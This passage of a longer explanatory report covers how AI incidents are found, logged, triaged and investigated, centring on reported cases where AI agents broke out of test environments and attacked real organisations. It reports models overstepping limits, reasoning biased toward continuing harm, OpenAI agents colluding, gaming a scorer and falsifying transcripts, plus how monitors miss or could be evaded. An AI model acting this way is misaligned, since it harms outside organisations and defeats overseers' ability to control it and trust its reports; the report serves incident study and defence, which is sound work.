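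In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus recall had worked. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true. If, hypothetically, there were 30 violations in the six months before the fix and 40 in the twelve months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by a third. NHTSA is right to investigate either way, because the recall was supposed to remove the fault.

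Waymo's crash record looked good throughout. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that they are safer. A regulator with only crash data would have had little reason to ask about school buses.

### What only the company can count

The Austin bus in the January case carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. A school district without such cameras would have much less to send to NHTSA, so the number of known cases depends partly on which buses have them. Waymo's cars all carry cameras, so the company can count how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed, before and after the fix. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report gives no comparable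 rate for Waymo's cars.

Even a company with complete logs has to know what to search for. A search for hard braking or a short time to collision would miss a car that rolls slowly past a stopped school bus when no child is in its path, so someone has to write a search for stopped school buses. An AI developer with millions of stored transcripts has the same problem.

California's new reports might not include such an event either. The car wasn't stuck and didn't brake hard, and the company could argue that no system had failed, since the software worked as programmed. The state might learn of it only if a police officer saw it.

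## How do AI developers find, classify and log incidents?

AI developers keep records of much of what their agents do, so they can often find an incident long after it happened. But before the summer of 2026, Anthropic checked only part of the records from its evaluations. According to its August account, it watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts after a test ended.

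Reviewing a sample of test runs works well for finding common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic later found that six of 141,006 test runs had involved break-ins at real organisations. If it had reviewed a random tenth of those runs, it would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶).

### Monitors, staff and strangers

Developers usually monitor released systems in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Slower classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous, recheck whatever the filters flag. Offline monitors periodically review the collected logs and can find patterns that a quick check would miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes between monitoring after the fact and controls that block an action, for agents inside the company.

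After the July incidents, Anthropic built a live classifier for its tests to detect attempts to break out of the test environment and unintended internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. This is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the monitors after seeing those incidents, and the next incident may look different.

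A live monitor can also be too strict to use. Anthropic has classifiers that stop its customers from using Claude for cyberattacks. When it ran them on transcripts of the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each one, including many before the model had reached the internet. One flag is enough to end a session, so a hacking test with these classifiers on would end almost immediately. The monitor for such a test has to detect attacks on the wrong target, which it can do only if someone has specified the allowed targets.

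Offline monitors have more time and can read the whole transcript, but they make mistakes too. A later test showed that one of Anthropic's new offline monitors would have missed the most serious case because it relied on the model's written statement that the environment was a simulation.

People find many incidents that monitors miss. In the cloud AI services, they reported 38.3% of incidents. That share may not hold for incidents involving agents, because it covers only incidents that a person or monitor noticed, and customers have good reason to complain when a service they pay for stops working.

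People whose systems an agent has entered may not complain, because they don't know it happened. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had detected the activity, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Even so, Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search.

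Outside researchers can also find incidents. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic gives staff an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for concerns, and it gives users an email address for safety issues. Staff can report problems that no transcript contains, such as a manager approving a test before anyone had checked its network settings.

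### One search after another

A competitor's disclosure prompted the largest searches so far. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started checking them for similar cases. It searched the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July.

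It was so fast partly because it used an *agentic search*, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while preparing transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, that was missing from the July report.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about one in 52. Claude reviewed those, identified the same four incidents again, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

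The two stages make sense because reading is much more expensive than scanning. Suppose, for illustration, that a transcript averages 25,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and that using a model to read a million tokens costs $1. Reading 9.2 million transcripts would then cost $230,000, and reading all 481 million would cost about $12 million. A smaller developer might not be able to afford either.

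Searching in two steps makes this saving possible, but it also adds a second chance to miss a real incident, an error called a *false negative*. If the scan for addresses caught 95% of incidents and Claude recognised 90% of those, the whole search would find about 86%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real percentages, and Anthropic may not know them either.

The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful but weak check. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). All four also happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, where internet access had been left open by mistake, so finding them is little evidence that the search could find a different kind of incident, such as an agent quietly altering a colleague's files.

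A better way to test the search is to plant staged incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and count how many it finds. If it finds 45 of 50 planted break-ins but only 20 of 50 planted false statements, the developer can trust a search that finds no break-ins more than one that finds no false statements.

### Why October brought different cases

A month after the big search, Anthropic published a report on milder cases. Besides the cases involving the web forms and the URL shorteners, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved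 homicide*.

This is consistent with the September result, because Anthropic had said only that it found nothing else *as severe*. It had also been looking for internet access as a sign of trouble. In Philadelphia, the model was supposed to be on the internet because the test used live webpages, so a web address in that transcript was normal and there was no break-in to detect.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, nearly three weeks after it published the results of the search, so the search had either left out that test or failed to flag it. Either would be understandable in a search for break-ins, but the search criteria strongly affect which incidents get recorded. If a developer writes "no further incidents found", it should also record which transcripts it searched, what it searched for and how well the search detected planted cases. Otherwise, someone reading the statement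 a year later will think the search ruled out far more than it did.

Searches can also find near misses, but someone has to record them. In August, Anthropic ran monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Among the runs inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it shouldn't. It did find various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. A register limited to harm would omit them all, even though an open connection was also the hazard behind the break-ins.

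### How severe was it?

*Triage* means deciding which events need attention first, and it usually starts with a severity rating. A single rating is awkward because the incident with the most serious impact may not be the most concerning, as Anthropic's incidents show. In July, the company said that the most serious impact came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it said it was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package to PyPI.

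Both judgements are reasonable, because the first rated the damage and the second rated the model's conduct. A developer that has to combine the two ratings into one number will hide one of them, and minor damage can easily hide alarming conduct.

Anthropic's September assessment also rated the models' conduct on a colour scale from green to red, which it called subjective. Mythos 5 got red for ignoring strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 got green for accepting that its target was real, although it attacked anyway, and yellow for showing too little concern about the effects. An outsider could disagree with any of these ratings, but each one refers to a specific behaviour.

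Published schemes for rating incidents are harder to find than those for rating models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels. These levels describe how dangerous a model's abilities could be, not how serious an incident was. The distinction matters because weaker models, such as the small one that sent the false tip, also cause incidents.

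The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of what AI companies publish, found no information on a framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The company has since said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

Lawmakers have mostly graded incidents by harm. Under the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The public databases use several classification systems at once. The AI Incident Database hosts one that sorts cases by harm and another that sorts them by the AI system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. The second also marks each label as "known"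 or "potential", which is a good idea for any register because the first explanation of an incident is often wrong. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these classification systems to the whole database.

A developer's own register would probably be more useful with three separate entries for each incident than with one score: what harm occurred, how far the agent exceeded its limits, and what stopped it. For the Philadelphia tip, the entries would be "none known beyond the effort of responding", "invented a witness statement to police" and "somebody else's spam filter". The last entry should give the incident much higher priority.

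### When people dismiss the alarm

Triage can also fail after a monitor has correctly flagged a problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. An automated review flagged suspect ones, such as tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and a person then had to decide whether each flag was right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic thinks that flaws of this kind may have contributed to the incidents, but it hasn't proved this.

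In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Real incidents are hard for reviewers to spot partly because false alarms can far outnumber them. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts in the September search, reviewers would have had to find the seven runs that mattered among about 9,200 false alarms. Someone who has just dismissed a few hundred false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next flag too. A developer can limit the damage by recording who dismissed each flag and why, and by having someone else re-read a random sample of the dismissed flags.

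### The ten federal practices

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance of October 2026 covers the whole process, from setting up a test to telling the public about an incident. The table is based on the National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practices | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents as little access as they need, use each machine once, allow only approved network connections, and have a fast way to stop an agent. Assess risks before a run, score severity, hold drills, and let outsiders report problems. |
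| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its scaffolding, the computer and the network. Keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve records, have people verify key facts, stop affected runs, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials the agent used. |
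| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies, test that the controls work, and record what risk remains and the decision to accept it. |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through. Meet legal duties first, then share near misses voluntarily. |

The guidance assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic's tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, so a single misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner was enough to make the internet reachable from the test environment.

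One of the easier suggestions to implement is to plant *canaries*, such as fake passwords or files that no legitimate task needs. An agent that accesses one has almost certainly gone somewhere it shouldn't, and developers can detect this without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

The guidance also recommends checking findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Anthropic's large search used Claude to judge transcripts of Claude. Another developer's model would also have blind spots, but they might be different.

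Recovery is harder when an incident happens during training, because a model that learns which actions trigger a monitor could be trained to avoid the monitor while continuing the behaviour. The agencies therefore advise developers not to reinforce the original behaviour or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic took this risk into account when it modified its live classifier for use in training.

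The Mitiga executive in TechRadar points out that the four layers in the monitoring advice leave out accounts and access tokens, which an agent acts through once a business has deployed it. The business keeps its own logs of these, and they are independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them. They are a good addition and would help with test incidents too. For example, when Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip, the police could confirm it from their own records.

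### What a usable log holds

The federal practices and Sidhu and colleagues between them cover most of what an investigator would want. A usable log holds at least the following:

- The exact model version, with a saved copy of the model if it is unreleased. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody can re-run a version that the developer has deleted.
- All prompts, including the standing instructions. In the four incidents, these never said which systems were off limits.
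- Every tool call and its result, in order and with the time, along with any reasoning text. The log should include calls that a control rejected, since a blocked attack is a near miss.
- The agent's permissions, such as its accounts and network routes, and any changes to them during the run.
- The environment, including software versions, sandbox settings and network traffic. A transcript can state that there is no internet while the network log shows a connection.
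- Human decisions, from the approval of the run to any dismissed alerts and the restart.

Records of human decisions are the easiest to lose, because people make those decisions in meetings and chat messages. Investigators can't tell from the transcript why two companies each misunderstood how the other had set up the network.

An agent must not be able to edit the log, and nobody should be able to turn it off by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for Anthropic's internal use turned off bioweapon filters for outside contractors who were giving feedback on its models. The same setting also stopped the system from recording the exchanges it should have flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access without the filters. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but finding dangerous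 exchanges would have meant searching some 133 million of them from scratch. Developers should use separate settings for a safeguard and its log, so that turning off the safeguard by mistake doesn't also stop the logging.

NIST plans to examine how its guide to managing logs should change for AI, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

### How long to keep it

The Mitiga executive says companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so an affected company with a 90-day limit would have deleted its January logs months earlier.

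The EU's stricter code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to keep documents about a serious incident for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. But this helps only with incidents that somebody has already found. The January transcripts were ordinary test records until August, and a developer that deleted such records after six months would have had no transcripts left to search.

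Storing text costs too little to justify deleting transcripts early. A 25,000-token transcript takes up about 100 kilobytes, so 481 million of them would fill 48 terabytes. Ordinary cloud storage costs around two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping them all would cost less than $1,000 a month. Saved models take up far more space. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 24 copies would need as much space as all those transcripts. Developers save many copies during training and will have to choose which to keep. The copies that acted on outside systems, including in near misses, are obvious first choices.

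Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Participants in the federal workshop pointed out that the prompts, outputs and tool records an investigator needs may contain sensitive information. Removing names helps, but someone can often work out who a person is from the remaining details. Test transcripts are safer than customers' conversations because most of the people in them are fictional. But transcripts of a break-in can still contain a real company's passwords and customer data, which the developer then has to protect from its own staff.

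*Clio* describes a system, built by researchers at Anthropic, that uses AI models to find patterns of use across millions of conversations. People see the combined results without reading the conversations themselves. The system could show that agents had started filling in more government forms than usual, but not what an agent wrote on a particular form, which an investigator would need to know. A developer could keep test transcripts for years, keep customers' conversations for a much shorter time, and require a recorded reason before anyone opens one. It would then lose the records of some incidents in customers' use that come to light late. This is a real drawback, but many customers would probably accept it.

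## How is an AI incident investigated?

After a developer has found an incident and saved the records, someone has to work out why it happened. Models often write out their reasons before they act, so an agent's transcript can seem to contain the answer. Anthropic relied on those written reasons when it first explained how its models had broken into real companies, but it withdrew part of that explanation six weeks later.

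### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. *System factors* exist before the agent gets its task, such as its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent came across. *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent handled the job, such as overlooking or misreading a warning, and they result from the other two groups of factors. Calling these errors cognitive does not imply that a model thinks as people do.

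| Kind of cause | Evidence that can reveal it | Example from Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training records, change logs, standing instructions, scaffolding code | Anthropic left out some training tasks that rewarded stopping at an obstacle |
| Contextual | User prompts, material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors | The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was |
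| Cognitive | Reasoning text, answers and actions, in order | A model treated signs of a real company as part of a simulation |

Investigators need this evidence because different causes can produce the same behaviour. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell which error the model made. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those errors would need different fixes, and telling them apart would take logs and reasoning text that the public doesn't have.

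Aviation's equivalent, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has separate levels for poor supervision and for the organisation as a whole. Ezell and colleagues mention organisational practices, but their scheme has no category for them. An investigator who followed it closely could report that the internet connection was open without asking whose job it was to check.

### An event that nobody can repeat exactly

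A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens, and a number called a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the temperature, the seed and the exact version of the model. Even with these details, rerunning the model may not reproduce the same text, because tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change a token, which may change everything after it.

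These differences add up. One of Anthropic's incidents involved 1,881 actions. If a re-run had a 99% chance of matching each action, its chance of matching all of them would be about 1 in 160 million (0.99¹⁸⁸¹). Investigators therefore have the model continue the saved transcript from a chosen point many times and count how often it does the same thing.

Investigators need a working copy of the model as well as its transcripts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the hacking, and closed it to researchers. That was sensible containment, but it meant that outside investigators couldn't question the model.

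Containment can also destroy evidence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software store since before the attack. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store because agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI should have copied the old store first, because the replacement erased the messages. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

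The outside systems a model interacted with are harder to preserve. Investigators can't responsibly let a model attack the same company again, so Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the real servers' replies. If those replies are unrealistic, the model under study may behave differently than it did in the incident.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, a company called Irregular, built the exercises. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

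- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package on PyPI. One of the 15 systems that ran it leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In one of them, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
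- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the quit command from working. After breaking into an outsider's machine, it read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic knew of the first three incidents. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). The prompts had said there was no internet, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

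Anthropic then examined those three incidents in more depth and published the results on 9 September. It used five methods, and each has a different weakness.

### Reading and questioning

The first method is to read a model's chain of thought alongside its actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and not okay, and then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Over the run, its reasoning treated what it saw as part of a simulation at 72% of its actions and clearly labelled it as real at only 1%.

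Anthropic showed the same material, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, so the model could recognise them. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet. A careful person who had read that statement would also have discounted the first few signs. But as signs continued to appear over more than 1,800 actions, the model should have discounted them less.

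The second method is to cut the transcript off at some point and insert a question, as if somebody had interrupted the test. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they could. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The evidence that its actions could affect real systems had grown over the same period, so the change in its answers is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

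However, the answers also depend on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the exchange as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the company. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it didn't cover them, though this was a leading question. When Anthropic re-ran key moments without asking anything, the model's reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

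### Changing the evidence

The third method, resampling, measures a model's behavior without relying on the model's own explanation of it. Investigators edit the transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the results with those from the unedited version. The table gives Anthropic's main comparisons.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | How often the model carried on |
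|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Added a notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
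| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company's name fictional | 100% |
| | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 0% |

The Mythos 5 results are the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the added signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour.

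Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already written that the company was real, so more proof of this made no difference, but it mostly held back once it had clear evidence that it lacked permission. A prompt that listed the permitted targets might have prevented that incident, but it would have been a weaker safeguard for Mythos 5. A reminder of the limits stopped that model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

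The research model stopped by itself in July, but this was mostly luck. When Anthropic let it continue from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs. An incident register that recorded only the July stop would make the model look more reliable than it was.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have stopped within 500 actions about 94% of the time (1 − 0.945⁵⁰). But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

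Resampling also pointed to a simple improvement. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had needed such a command, having tried to quit eight times.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up questions most, because researchers have more practice interpreting them. For this incident, resampling seems more useful, since the dispute is about whether the model's own account is reliable. But resampling isn't a clean experiment, because the model continues from a transcript that already contains hours of its own misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely.

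### Looking inside and starting again

*Interpretability* tools examine a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into a plain-language description. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), the tool's description suggested that they were real. This may mean that the model had information it left out of its reasoning. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and without knowing how often it does so here, nobody can tell whether 19% is high. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive by itself.

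The fifth method is to build a similar exercise from scratch and run it many times, which avoids starting from a transcript full of earlier misconduct. Anthropic simulated an internet, gave models a task they couldn't solve within the rules, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

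Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is one over Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than both newer models, and it had attacked a real company in four runs. A low score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe outside it. In a second simulation, which tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried and Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in every simulation, but its chart for the sandbox test shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%.

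The rates are also hard to apply to real use, because the software that ran the capture-the-flag simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only after writing that something about the situation was fake, which is correct in a simulation. This is still worrying because models can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world, and two of them had already mistaken the real internet for a copy.

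### No single root cause

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and did not find a single root cause.

Milder versions appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so training didn't seem to be making them more common. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks with no working solution. The websites really were simulated, so a model could have learned from such tasks to assume that websites elsewhere were simulated too, but Anthropic hasn't shown that this happened.

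The best lead in an investigation is a decision that people made. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first version's training included some early tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries. In such tasks, a model may earn its reward only by accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic worried that these tasks were making the model lazy, and its staff found the second version more usable. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

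Anthropic later trained a copy of Mythos 5 from a midpoint in training with a broader set of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The omission probably made the most serious incident more likely, but it can't explain what the other models did.

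Sometimes an incident has no single cause. Ezell and colleagues recount how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Investigators who had to name one root cause would get such a case wrong.

### Facts early, causes later

Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what its models believed when the main evidence was what the models had written. It had kept the first analysis short so it could disclose the incidents quickly.

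Quick disclosure was still right because the affected companies needed to know that someone had their data, and other developers could check their own tests for the same fault. Waiting until September for a better theory would have delayed both the notice and the checks. The July report also said that Anthropic's understanding might change, and it warned against reading much into a comparison of three incidents.

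By July, Anthropic already had the passage in which Mythos 5 wrote that the upload would be wrong if the internet was real, and it had decided that the model's conduct fell short. It could have published those facts and left the cause open, as aviation investigators do in a preliminary report. Saying that the incidents were "closer to" an operational failure favoured the company, since a faulty connection is easier to fix than a faulty model.

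The operational explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. They also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they encountered real systems. Both failures were necessary for the incidents to occur, so classifying the incidents as closer to one or the other doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

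Even a careful account of an incident can need correcting. Anthropic corrected two details of the September assessment the day after it appeared, including the number of outside systems the research model had entered. The model had tried to enter several but got into only one.

### Hugging Face: what the agents were after

OpenAI's incident was much larger. In early July, the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are accidentally impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

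According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had inferred from a published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

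The agents were also organised. One gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. When agents were running out of budget, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but produce information for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board before the attack joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but also that it might help the others. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could be part of the explanation.

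Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack. None of its released models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat its scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Cheating learned in training might therefore be a cause, but the simulations were much simpler than the real incident and used a different company's model.

The most troubling finding for investigators is that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But a successful large-scale forgery might not be visible in a transcript, so investigators need network records from somewhere the agents can't reach.

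### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out one joint investigation. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The investigation was originally planned for two days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. It usually referred to the agent that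 had given out many of the assignments. If the investigators had written their report after two days, they would probably have misunderstood how the group of agents worked.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. When reading transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch it lying but says it can't rule that out. Federal guidance has since recommended a second check by a model from another family, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to another company.

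OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report points out every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to make that trade-off.

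OpenAI wrote its own report, partly informed by METR's work. METR didn't check the report or see it before publication. METR's remit didn't cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, the planned fixes, the agents' message boards in training since May, or their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also couldn't explain why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a safeguard or an accident stopped them. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

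The largest gap is in explaining how the behaviour arose in training. METR's own proposal for independent investigations includes that question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower ones establishing the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fits the narrower kind.

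One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, required by law if companies won't offer it. The criticism of the terms is fair, though OpenAI extended the visits and handed over far more data than it first planned. If OpenAI hadn't invited the investigators, the public would have had only the company's account.

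METR has better terms for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. METR's investigators could ask those employees how Anthropic and Irregular came to leave the internet connection open. In its July report, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies but did not say who had misunderstood what. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

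## How does a slow investigation hide risk?

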